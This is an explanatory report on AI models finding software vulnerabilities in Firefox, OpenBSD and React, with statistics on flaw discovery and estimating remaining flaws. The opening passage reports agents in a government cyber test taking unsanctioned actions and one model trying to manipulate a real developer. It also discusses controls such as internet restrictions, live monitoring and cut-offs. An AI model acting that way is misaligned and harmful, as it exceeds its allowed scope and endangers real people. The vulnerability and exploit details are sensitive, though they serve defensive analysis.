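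The most serious danger is that agents attack somebody else. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models with internet access on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. One model, Mythos 5, tried to manipulate a real programmer. AISI paused its riskiest tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests.

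The ARTEMIS agents stayed within scope, but a person watched each of them, which would be expensive to do all year. Written instructions are not enough either. Restricting the test machine's outgoing connections, as OpenAI now does in its research network, is a much stronger limit, but an agent could still reach an unapproved system through an approved one. The hospital therefore also needs an automatic cut-off and someone on call who can use it.

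Defenders can also learn to ignore alarms when testing is constant. Staff who see their own agents attacking every day can easily attribute anything suspicious to them, much as OpenAI's staff did when they let their test continue in June. The EU's rules suggest a remedy. Defenders respond as if the attack were real, and a control team that knows what the testers are doing steps in only if the response would escalate too far. The hospital could adopt this simply by giving one manager a live record of the agents' actions. An alarm that doesn't match the record probably comes from a real intruder.

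## Firefox: one browser searched by successive AI models

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, repeated its search for flaws in 2026 as stronger AI models became available. Two models from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each found serious vulnerabilities that year. Firefox is a hard target because its source code is public and human researchers and fuzzers had been searching it for years. It also has to run code from any website its user visits, much as Hugging Face has to open any dataset a stranger uploads.

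### Three searches in one year

Anthropic first gave Claude Opus 4.6 old versions of Firefox and asked it to find flaws that people had already reported. The model found a high percentage of them, but some might have been in its training data. Anthropic therefore moved it to the current version, where anything it found would be new. The search started with the JavaScript engine, the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. After 20 minutes, the model reported a *use-after-free*, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. While Anthropic's researchers checked and submitted that finding, the model produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

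Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one first. The search covered nearly 6,000 files over two weeks in January, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reports Claude Opus 4.6 Discovered 22 New Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026). Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which Mozilla classed 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. That is about a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. The other 90 or so reports did not concern security, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

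Mozilla next built its own harness and ran it with Opus 4.6. Anthropic then gave Mozilla early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single April release.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, to a small group of approved customers. The model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI sent Mozilla evidence and repeatable tests for these flaws.

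| Model | Who ran the search | Vulnerabilities | High-severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 22 | 14 | Mostly Firefox 148 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mozilla | 271 | 180 | Firefox 150 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | 81 | 81 | Several autumn releases, probably |

OpenAI's figure counts only high-severity flaws, so the fair comparison is with Mythos Preview's 180 high-severity flaws, not the full 271. The Mythos row also omits flaws the model found that Mozilla fixed in other releases.

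### The 81 flaws and Firefox 159

Firefox 159 came out on 27 October, nine days before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, and fixed 167 vulnerabilities. Of these, 108 were high-severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). The headline of TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's AI with finding all 167, but the article says only that dozens came from OpenAI's tools. Even if this release fixed all 81, it also fixed 86 others.

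Firefox 159 probably didn't fix all 81 vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), published two weeks earlier, already credits at least six high-severity flaws to Amy Burnett of OpenAI. Other fixes may have come after Firefox 159, since EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported on 7 November only that Mozilla had begun to distribute updates. The Firefox 158 advisory names Burnett and OpenAI but no model, so some of OpenAI's finds may have come from models other than GPT-6 Cyber.

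The figures of 81 and 167 therefore almost certainly overlap, and adding them would count many flaws twice. The exact number of shared flaws is unclear.

### Mozilla's harness, step by step

Mozilla had experimented with AI code audits for several years. It asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and point out vulnerabilities, but the models raised too many false alarms for Mozilla to use them widely.

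The newer models can test their own suspicions. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a harness built on the company's existing fuzzing systems. One flaw that it describes involved HTML tables. Firefox kept a row count in a space that could hold numbers only up to 65,535. It normally capped the count, but a special setting for table cells bypassed the cap, so a longer table could overflow the space. Fuzzers had missed this for years. A search for such a flaw goes roughly like this:

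1. **Choose a file.** Engineers pick promising code using their own judgement and automated signals. Each job runs on a temporary virtual machine and concentrates on one file, such as the one that lays out tables.
2. **Form a suspicion.** The instructions tell the model that this code contains a bug and ask it to find the bug. The model might suspect that the special setting avoids the cap.
3. **Build and run a test.** The model writes a web page that should trigger the fault and opens it in Firefox. A tool called AddressSanitizer can report when the browser uses memory incorrectly.
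4. **Discard what does not reproduce.** If the page does nothing unusual, the model can revise its idea or drop it. No engineer has to read the failed guess.
5. **Remove duplicates.** Several jobs may find the same flaw by different routes, and Mozilla may already know about it.
6. **Rank.** Engineers assess how serious the remaining flaws are.
7. **Fix.** Engineers write and review a patch. Anthropic also used models to draft patches, with one automatic check that the original failure had gone and another that the rest of the program still worked.
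8. **Release.** Mozilla tests the fix and ships it with a security advisory. It normally keeps the detailed report private for several months, to protect people who update late.

Telling the model that a bug exists, which is untrue for many files, would by itself make false reports more likely. The instruction works because the test in steps 3 and 4 filters out those reports. Mozilla's engineers watched single jobs and adjusted the instructions before running many jobs at once.

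This division of work also lets Mozilla swap in a new model. Every model gets the same file and tools and has to produce a test that makes Firefox fail. The harness doesn't depend on how the model reasons, and a test that makes Firefox fail is equally convincing whichever model wrote it. Mozilla had the whole system running with a publicly available model before it received Mythos Preview, so it could start using the new model immediately. Mozilla found that a better model improved several steps at once, because the model was better at identifying possible flaws, wrote better tests and explained the flaws more clearly.

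Mozilla calls swapping models trivial, which is fair for the search but not for the work that follows. More than 100 people contributed code to the spring effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. The supplier of the hospital's patient portal could borrow a harness from another project, but it would still need its own system for removing duplicate reports and getting fixes to customers.

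### April's 423 fixes

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla says the 111 bugs found internally outside the main batch divide roughly into thirds, so three of the figures below are approximate.

| Source of the April fixes | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
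| Other AI models in the same harness | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal techniques | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| **Total** | **423** |

The harness accounts for more than four-fifths of the total, but the last two sources still produced about 78 fixes, roughly three times the number in a normal month of 2025. Mozilla had noticed a marked increase in outside reports over the previous few months. Some of the people sending them were probably using AI too, so a comparison of April with 2025 that credits AI only with what the harness found would understate AI's contribution.

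Mozilla's public advisories can give a very different count. In April, the company grouped its internal finds, so three CVE identifiers covered 316 bugs in Firefox 150. By Firefox 158, it was giving each bug its own identifier. The 77 flaws reported in eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) and the 167 reported for Firefox 159 were counted the new way, so they can be compared with each other but not with earlier CVE counts. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn that CVE counts are an unreliable measure of security because software makers do not have to assign identifiers to flaws they find themselves.

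The severity ratings are more informative. This table compares Mythos Preview's batch with all the vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159, from every source.

| Severity | Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 | All sources, Firefox 159 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 180 (66%) | 108 (65%) |
| Moderate | 80 (30%) | 52 (31%) |
| Low | 11 (4%) | 7 (4%) |

The proportions of serious and minor flaws hardly changed between the April and October batches, which suggests that the April search did not remove most of the serious ones. This evidence is weak, because OpenAI may have chosen to concentrate on serious flaws.

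### Why a high-severity bug is not a working attack

Mozilla rates a vulnerability high if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. A moderate flaw could do as much harm, but only if the victim does something unusual and complicated. A low one is little more than an annoyance. Mozilla reserves the top rating, critical, for flaws that meet the same technical standard as high but are already public or that attackers are known to be using.

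None of these ratings requires a working exploit. Mozilla rates a bug high if it shows certain symptoms, such as a use-after-free, and assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. This leaves engineers more time for repairs and keeps them from dismissing a dangerous flaw because one of them couldn't exploit it. It also means that the count of 180 high-severity bugs doesn't show how many could actually be used to take over a computer.

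Firefox applies the assume-breach principle inside a single program. It runs each website's code in a *sandbox*, a separate process with very limited access to the computer. A more privileged *parent process* handles the tasks that the sandbox isn't allowed to do. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the JavaScript engine usually controls only the sandboxed process and needs a second flaw to escape from it. Among other defenses, the operating system places programs at unpredictable positions in memory to make attacks harder.

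Suppose an attacker knows five flaws that give control of the sandboxed process and two that escape from it, and any of the five works with either of the two, making ten possible attacks. Mozilla would leave two attacks possible if it repaired four of the five entry flaws, but none if it repaired just the two escapes. This is a good reason to search the boundary between the processes especially hard, and Mozilla looked for sandbox escapes in its first experiments with its harness.

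To find sandbox escapes, Mozilla lets the model change Firefox's code, provided the changed code runs only in the sandboxed process. This imitates an attacker who has already taken over that process, so many of the reported escapes would be useless to an attacker without another flaw.

To test how far Opus 4.6 was from a real attack, Anthropic gave it the vulnerabilities the company had reported to Mozilla and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. The model succeeded with two of the vulnerabilities after several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000. Both exploits worked only in a test version of Firefox from which Anthropic had removed the sandbox and some other protections. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but doubted that this would last long.

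In OpenAI's tests on Linux, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. Linux and Firefox have different defences, so these results don't show how many of the Firefox flaws the model could exploit. But they make it unwise to leave a serious bug unrepaired just because a model failed to exploit it in February.

Lower severity ratings are not completely reliable either. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber showed 30 known Firefox issues to be more severe than first reported, so anyone who had delayed fixing them because of their original ratings would have underestimated the risk. Mozilla also routinely fixes moderate and low-severity bugs, partly as an extra layer of defence.

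### The attack that stopped working

Mozilla's engineers also read the harness's logs to see which of the models' attempts had failed. Many had failed because of a change Mozilla made before the 2026 searches.

In JavaScript, objects can inherit properties from a shared object called a *prototype*. Suppose a program checks whether a user's record is marked "administrator". If the record has no such mark, the program looks for one on the prototype. If an attacker adds the mark to the prototype, every user looks like an administrator. Several security researchers had used versions of this attack, called *prototype pollution*, against Firefox's parent process to escape the sandbox.

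Mozilla froze these prototypes by default instead of repairing each route that the researchers reported. Code cannot change a frozen prototype after it has been set up, so an attacker may still find a new way to reach one but gains nothing by doing so. In 2026 the models repeatedly tried this kind of escape, and the frozen prototypes stopped them.

The repair to the table flaw protects one piece of code, and a stronger model can look for a similar mistake elsewhere. Freezing the prototypes also protects against attack routes that nobody has found yet. Azure's Green Team had the same aim when it tackled passwords in source code.

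The logs are better evidence than a lack of bug reports would be, because they record models trying the attack. But Mozilla doesn't say how many attempts there were or how close any came. A future model might also find a way around the freeze, because removing a class of flaws is only as reliable as the code that enforces the new rule. One of the AI-found flaws bypassed another general defence. Firefox isolates certain software libraries from the rest of the process they run in, so that a flaw in a library should do little harm. The model escaped this isolation through a gap in the checks on data coming back from the isolated side.

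It can also leave much larger classes untouched. Most of the vulnerabilities in Firefox 159 were memory errors such as use-after-free, according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026). Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, but rewriting a browser is a huge job and can introduce new mistakes. Deleting an old feature is sometimes easier. The spring search found several high-severity flaws in XSLT, an old system for transforming documents, including one that was 20 years old. Removing XSLT would eliminate all its flaws, including undiscovered ones, but would break any website that still uses it.

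Mozilla has to fix individual bugs first, because attackers could exploit a known flaw before a redesign is finished. AI search can also help Mozilla choose what to redesign next. If a model keeps finding the same mistake in different files, that pattern is probably more useful to the engineers than any single report.

### Too many changes to credit the model

The sequence looks like a ranking of three models, but several other things changed between searches.

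Anthropic ran the first search with its own tools, Mozilla the second with a harness it was still improving, and OpenAI the third. Anthropic began with the JavaScript engine, while Mozilla began with sandbox escapes. Firefox also changed throughout the year as engineers repaired old flaws and added new code. There is no common measure of effort either, so Opus 4.6's two weeks of searching might have used far more or far less computing than the search that found the 271 flaws.

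The order in which models search also affects how many flaws each one finds. If two equally good models can each find 60 of a program's 100 flaws, with 40 in common, the first to search finds 60. If engineers fix those before the second model starts, it can find only 20. GPT-6 Cyber searched Firefox after Mozilla had already fixed hundreds of flaws, so its lower count is not evidence that it was weaker than Mythos Preview.

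April's figures avoid one of these problems because Mozilla ran several models in the same harness. Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 fixes and the other models for about 37. Mozilla does not report how long each model ran or which files it searched, so the difference may partly reflect how much Mozilla used each one. Its engineers' view that the better model improved the whole process is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it deserves weight because they watched both models work.

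A proper comparison would give each model the same version of Firefox and the same files, harness and computing budget, then count the distinct flaws each found. OpenAI ran a similar comparison for exploits. On Linux, GPT-6 Cyber wrote 948 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 with the same research harness. This is strong evidence that the model matters a great deal for writing exploits, and it suggests that the model matters for finding flaws too.

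A large, well-organised search of Firefox with an excellent model did not rid the browser of serious flaws. Whatever the mix of causes, a later search found dozens more within about six months.

### Are the zero-days numbered?

Mozilla was very optimistic in April, when it announced the 271 fixes under the title "The zero-days are numbered". Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also said that the browser's defects were finite and that defenders could at last find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

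Any one version of Firefox has a finite number of flaws, but Mozilla now releases a new main version every two weeks, and new code brings new mistakes. The claim that flaws are finite matters only if Mozilla can remove them faster than it adds them and get close enough to zero that attackers have trouble finding one.

The later finds suggest that it was not yet close. The 81 flaws GPT-6 Cyber found were all high-severity. A week after the 167 fixes in Firefox 159, Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159.0.1* (2026) reported another high-severity flaw, and Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026) added two more on 17 November.

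The monthly total did not return to normal after April. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla shipped more than seven times as many security fixes between February and late October as in the same part of 2025. At 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025, seven times as many would be between 1,260 and 1,890. Subtracting the fixes from February to April leaves an average of roughly 115 to 225 a month from May to October, which is well below April's peak but still several times the 2025 rate.

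Mozilla can fairly reply that it never said the work was finished, and in May it acknowledged that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. A high count also means that defenders are finding flaws that would otherwise have stayed in the browser. Mozilla's own staff found all three of the November flaws just mentioned. None of the 167 vulnerabilities in Firefox 159 was rated critical, which under Mozilla's definition means that none was public or known to be in use by attackers. If defenders keep finding flaws first, a stream of repairs would be a sign of success for some time.

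Mozilla also wrote in April that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The autumn's finds seem to fit this, since the OpenAI finds listed for Firefox 158 include an integer overflow and boundary-checking errors, both very familiar kinds of mistake. The supply of bugs to find should eventually shrink if stronger models mostly find familiar mistakes faster, but each new model could in effect enlarge it if they start to find kinds of flaw that nobody had thought to look for.

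This reply is convincing that Mozilla was ahead of attackers in 2026, but less so that it had won decisively, because its lead depended on getting the strongest models first. Antipov reports Mozilla's view that early access exposed many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so Mozilla would have to repeat the search quickly with each new generation. It also has to get the fixes onto users' computers, since attackers can build exploits from them once they are published. Smaller projects may have neither the early access nor 100 people to write and review patches.

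The ages of the autumn flaws would be better evidence about Holley's prediction than another total. If most of them were in code that Mozilla had written since April, the company may be clearing out the old flaws, and it would do best to check every change before release, as it has started to do. If many were as old as the 20-year-old XSLT flaw, Mythos Preview missed many flaws in the spring, and the next model will probably find more that GPT-6 Cyber missed.

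## OpenBSD: whether old software runs out of flaws

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have put security first since the 1990s. It changes more slowly than Firefox, with a new version about every six months, so it is a better test of whether the number of flaws in a program falls over time. In 2006, researchers found that people were reporting its oldest flaws less and less often. That seems to conflict with a discovery twenty years later, when Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that dated from the 1990s.

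### Milk or wine

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) asked whether software security improves with age. They started from OpenBSD 2.3, released in May 1998, and collected the vulnerabilities reported over the next 7.5 years. For each one, they read old versions of the source code to find when programmers introduced the flaw. They called a flaw *foundational* if version 2.3 already contained it. The distinction matters because new code brings new flaws, so the total number of reports can stay level even while the old flaws run out.

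Of the 140 vulnerabilities in the study, 87 were foundational. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals (43 to 73 and 18 to 38) do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the decline was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the foundational flaws, and 61% of the code in the last version studied had not changed since version 2.3.

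Ozment and Schechter also tried seven statistical models that estimate how many faults remain in a program from the lengthening gaps between discoveries. Only one fitted well enough to use. According to that model, the expected rate of reports fell from one every 20 days to one every 42, and people had found 67.6% of the foundational flaws by November 2005. This implies a total of about 129, of which about 42 were still undiscovered.

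The study's main weakness is that it has no data on how much effort went into looking for flaws. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that reports would have halved anyway if half as many people had been looking. They also had to count some bundles of fixes as a single flaw, which may make the number of remaining flaws seem to fall faster than it did.

Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* The number of known flaws per line of code fell with almost every release. But the code added in each release was not reliably safer than older additions, so the improvement came mostly from repairing inherited code. Recent releases also appear to have fewer flaws than they do, because some have not been found yet.

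### The flaw from the 1990s

The flaw that Mythos Preview found is in *selective acknowledgement*, a feature that lets a computer tell a sender which pieces of data have arrived, so the sender resends only the missing ones. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the code checked the end of each acknowledged range but not the start, which was harmless by itself. A second mistake could crash the system, but only if the same number was both below one limit and above a higher one. This was possible because these numbers wrap around like a car's mileage counter, so a start value far enough away could pass both tests. An attacker could therefore remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that responded to ordinary internet connections.

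Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

OpenBSD (2026) issued a fix on 25 March, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, doubts that anyone used the flaw in an attack and notes that the project classed the fix as a reliability fix, not a security fix. The find is impressive mainly because the flaw had survived so long in carefully reviewed code. The flaw could do only limited harm because it let an attacker crash a machine but not control it.

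The find is consistent with the 2006 result, because the rate of reports can fall while some flaws stay hidden for decades. OpenBSD's list of changes shows that selective acknowledgement was added after version 2.4, so the flaw was not foundational. Ozment and Schechter would have assigned it to version 2.5, whose new code had six known flaws when their study ended. Even if it had been foundational, their estimate allowed for about 42 more foundational flaws.

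A more general explanation is that the 2006 figures reflect what people examining OpenBSD between 1998 and 2005 could find. They contain little information about what a very different searcher would find in the same code.

### Does fixing flaws use them up?

Ozment and Schechter were answering Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, published in 2004 and in a journal version in 2005. Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for many years. He saw no convincing decline in three of the four operating systems he examined, and other factors may have explained the decline in the fourth. If a program has so many flaws that repairs hardly reduce their number, fixing one does little to stop an attacker, who can find another.

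Ozment and Schechter replied that the database Rescorla used did not reliably record when flaws were introduced. They chose OpenBSD partly because a failure to improve there would have suggested that less careful projects were not improving either. Their positive result is harder to generalise, because OpenBSD's developers are unusually devoted to security and ordinary projects may not run out of old flaws, even slowly, as OpenBSD did.

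Other work suggests that flaw reports depend heavily on the people looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, described a "honeymoon" between a new release and its first reported flaw, which they attributed to the time attackers need to learn the code. A model that can read an unfamiliar program in minutes could make that honeymoon much shorter.

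The value of a repair also depends on whether someone else would have found the same flaw. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. On average, an exploit and the flaw behind it survived 6.9 years after the first discovery. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile.

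These figures partly supported Rescorla's doubt. If a defender finds and fixes 100 such flaws, outsiders would have disclosed only about six of them within a year anyway. But disclosures don't include flaws that someone found and kept secret, so the true rate of rediscovery was probably higher.

### The rising price of the next flaw

Fuzzing tests diminishing returns more cleanly than human research does because researchers can measure the effort exactly. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same flaws in half the time. But finding more flaws in the same time required many more machines, perhaps twice as many for each additional flaw.

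A fuzzer finds a flaw when one of its generated inputs triggers it. If one input in a thousand triggers a flaw, the fuzzer needs about a thousand attempts to find it. It finds the easily triggered flaws first, so the remaining ones are harder to trigger. Suppose each remaining flaw is half as likely to be triggered as the one before. Each then takes twice as many attempts to find, and getting ten flaws further in the same time requires 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many machines.

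This shows only that one search method is running out of flaws it can find with reasonable effort, not that the program is running out of flaws. A different method can start with flaws that are much easier for it to find, before its returns also diminish.

Fuzzers had heavily tested FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that had been exploitable since 2010. The flaw appears only when a single video frame is divided into 65,536 slices, and real videos use a handful. A fuzzer that alters ordinary videos at random is extremely unlikely to produce such a frame. A model that reads the code can detect that a counter has no upper limit while the table storing its values does, and then build a frame that brings the counter to that limit. For that model, how hard the flaw is to find depends on how hard the mistake is to understand, not on how rarely random input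 triggers it. The OpenBSD flaw was also hard to trigger at random, because it needed a number about two billion away from any sensible value.

An improved search can find more flaws without using a newer model. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team from Arizona State University described searching the Linux kernel with older GPT models, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*. The models found about 300 flaws at first, about 600 after the team improved the workflow, and about 1,000 after the team trained them on the properties of known vulnerabilities. The team could not write reports fast enough to keep pace with the findings, so these totals probably include many flaws that the kernel's developers had not yet confirmed.

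AI searches should eventually meet diminishing returns too, and some already do. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave seven models the same 12 parts of Windows, without source code, and up to three million output tokens (units of text) for each search. In the last million tokens, Grok 4.7 found only one more flaw and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only two, but GPT-6 Sol found 43, almost twice as many as in the million before. An organisation that stopped searching once a weaker model was finding almost nothing new would have badly underestimated how many flaws were left.

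### The pool equation

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats a system's hidden flaws as a pool that fills and drains. Over any period,

change in hidden flaws = flaws introduced − flaws found − flaws removed by redesign.

The last term covers flaws that disappear without anyone finding them, for example when developers delete an old feature. A flaw that somebody finds no longer counts as hidden, but it remains dangerous until developers fix it and users install the fix.

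Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program starts with 1,000 hidden flaws, searchers find 20% of the hidden flaws each year, and nobody redesigns anything. If developers add no new code, 800 remain hidden after one year and 640 after two. If they add code containing 100 new flaws each year, the number falls to 900 after one year and 820 after two.

| Years | Hidden flaws, no new code | Hidden flaws, 100 added a year |
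|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 800 | 900 |
| 5 | 328 | 664 |
| 10 | 107 | 554 |
| 20 | 12 | 506 |

The pool shrinks towards zero if no new code is added, but if new code brings 100 flaws a year, it settles at 500, because finding 20% of 500 removes 100 a year. In general, the pool settles at the net number of flaws added each year (those introduced minus those removed by redesign) divided by the share found. Either doubling the share found to 40% or halving the number of new flaws would lower the level to 250, so checking code before release can be as useful as searching old code twice as effectively.

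The equation can also reproduce both OpenBSD findings. Suppose the program with no new code contains another 500 flaws that the existing searchers cannot recognise. These searchers find 200 flaws in the first year and only 27 in the tenth, so reports fall by 87%. But 607 of the original 1,500 flaws remain, a fall of only 60%. If a new model can then find 20% of the remaining flaws each year, it finds 121 in its first year. Somebody looking only at the reports would think the program had suddenly become worse, although the only changes to it were repairs.

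### Estimating what is left

Nobody can count hidden flaws directly, but the overlap between two searches can be used to estimate how many there are. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one model finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 20 appear on both lists. The second model found 20 of the first model's 100, or 20%. If it is equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 80 finds are 20% of the total, which must be 400:

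*N* = (100 × 80) / 20 = 400.

Together the models found 160 different flaws (100 + 80 − 20), so about 240 should remain.

The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If the program contains another 600 flaws that neither model can detect, the lists and the estimate stay the same, but the true total is 1,000. The estimate is also too low, though less severely, when the same flaws are easy for both models to find. Their lists then overlap more than they would if the searches were independent, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

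*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 known flaws in open-source software and found that they tended to miss the same ones. Each model got four attempts and was told which files to examine. With a short briefing on the code, the models individually found between 38 and 65 of the flaws. All ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. If their successes had been independent, the ten together would almost certainly have found every flaw, and probably no single flaw would have been found by all of them.

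Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in programs written in C, which is also OpenBSD's main language. The test may understate the share of flaws that AI misses, because an AI system from AISLE, the company behind the study, had already found all 95 flaws in it. But more capable models might have found some of the 11. *QuiLL* (2025) reported a similar pattern among older models, which succeeded on many of the same flaws and failed together on others.

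Models differ in whether they find moderately difficult flaws. Kim and colleagues examined 110 cases in which a model had found a previously unknown Windows flaw. In 77 of them, another model had already inspected the same function and never reported a flaw there. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three other models on the files containing six flaws associated with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The experiment cannot show how much of the gap with Mythos Preview came from the model, since Anthropic may have searched much harder.

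Repeating a search with the same model helps less than changing the model. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran each of its models twice on the same software. Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of the flaws it found turned up in both runs. A second run is therefore worthwhile, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many flaws remain, because a model probably misses the same kinds of flaws both times. In *HoF-Bench*, one attempt by each of the four best models found about 68 flaws, compared with 65 from four attempts by the best model alone. Twelve attempts spread over three cheap models found 70, for about half the cost of the best model's four attempts.

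Overlap can also be misleadingly small. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects together and compared them with agents that each had a separate assignment. PentesterLab (2026) reported that the two groups found surprisingly few of the same flaws. Searchers who look in different places will have few finds in common even if the program contains few flaws, which makes the estimate too high. The same happens if developers fix the flaws the first model found before the second model starts, as Mozilla did with Firefox.

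A project that wants a useful estimate should therefore give the same version and files to very different searchers, merge duplicate reports, and treat the result as a rough minimum. The searchers could be, for example, a language model and either a fuzzer or a human expert. They could still miss the same flaws, but this is less likely than with two language models.

### Finding the same flaw twice

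Flaws are harder to keep secret when different models find the same ones. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) wrote in April that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days needed to get a fix accepted. Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that people report "maybe a third" of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once. Duplicate reports can also come further apart, as when AISLE reported a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL on 6 January and Anthropic independently reported it 63 days later.

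RAND's figure of 5.7% a year measures something different from these much higher rates. RAND tracked flaws that skilled people had chosen to keep for attacks, while the maintainers see whatever many people with similar tools find at the same time, which probably includes a lot of easy flaws. The comparison is still good evidence that a flaw current models can find is unlikely to remain one group's secret for 6.9 years.

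This weakens Rescorla's argument, because repairing a flaw achieves far more if an attacker with a similar model would have found it next week than if no attacker would have found it. Frequent duplicates also suggest that searchers are using up the flaws that current models find easily. They don't indicate how many flaws remain that only the next model will recognise.

### OpenBSD's repairs since May

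OpenBSD's list of fixes suggests that the discovery of flaws has restarted. Version 7.9 was released on 19 May 2026, and its published fixes had reached number 54 by 14 November. Fixes for version 7.7, released in spring 2025, had reached only number 13 by late October of that year. One of the November fixes closed a flaw that let a user at a machine's console take complete control of the machine.

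The numbers are a crude measure because they include reliability fixes and because a single fix can cover many flaws. One fix for Unbound, an internet name-lookup program that OpenBSD takes from another project, lists 35 CVE identifiers. The list of fixes does not usually name the finders, so we can't tell from it how many used AI. At least one did, since OpenBSD's development log for 30 September credits a repair in its remote-login software to Chris Rohlf, working with Claude and Anthropic.

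The most telling entries concern isakmpd, a program that negotiates encryption keys. It has been part of OpenBSD since version 2.4 in 1998, and Ozment and Schechter counted two vulnerabilities that arrived with it. On 7 October 2026, the developers fixed what they called "numerous bugs" in it. They also deleted some of its debugging and logging features so that two of OpenBSD's protections could restrict what the program can do and which files it can reach. They said this would limit the damage from "undiscovered bugs". On 20 October they fixed another flaw that could crash the program, and on 5 November they fixed several more.

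## React in December 2025: one fix followed by more flaws

React, a free library for building websites, needed one repair after another, as did OpenBSD's isakmpd. On 3 December 2025 its developers announced a critical flaw and released a fix. Within eight days they had announced two more flaws in the same code, and their first repair for one of those was incomplete.

### The flaw and the first attacks

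React can run partly in a visitor's browser and partly on the website's server. When the visitor submits a form, for example, React can turn the submission into a request to run a particular function on the server. The server rebuilds the function call from the request, a step called *deserialisation*. This is risky because an attacker can write the request by hand and include values that no ordinary browser would send.

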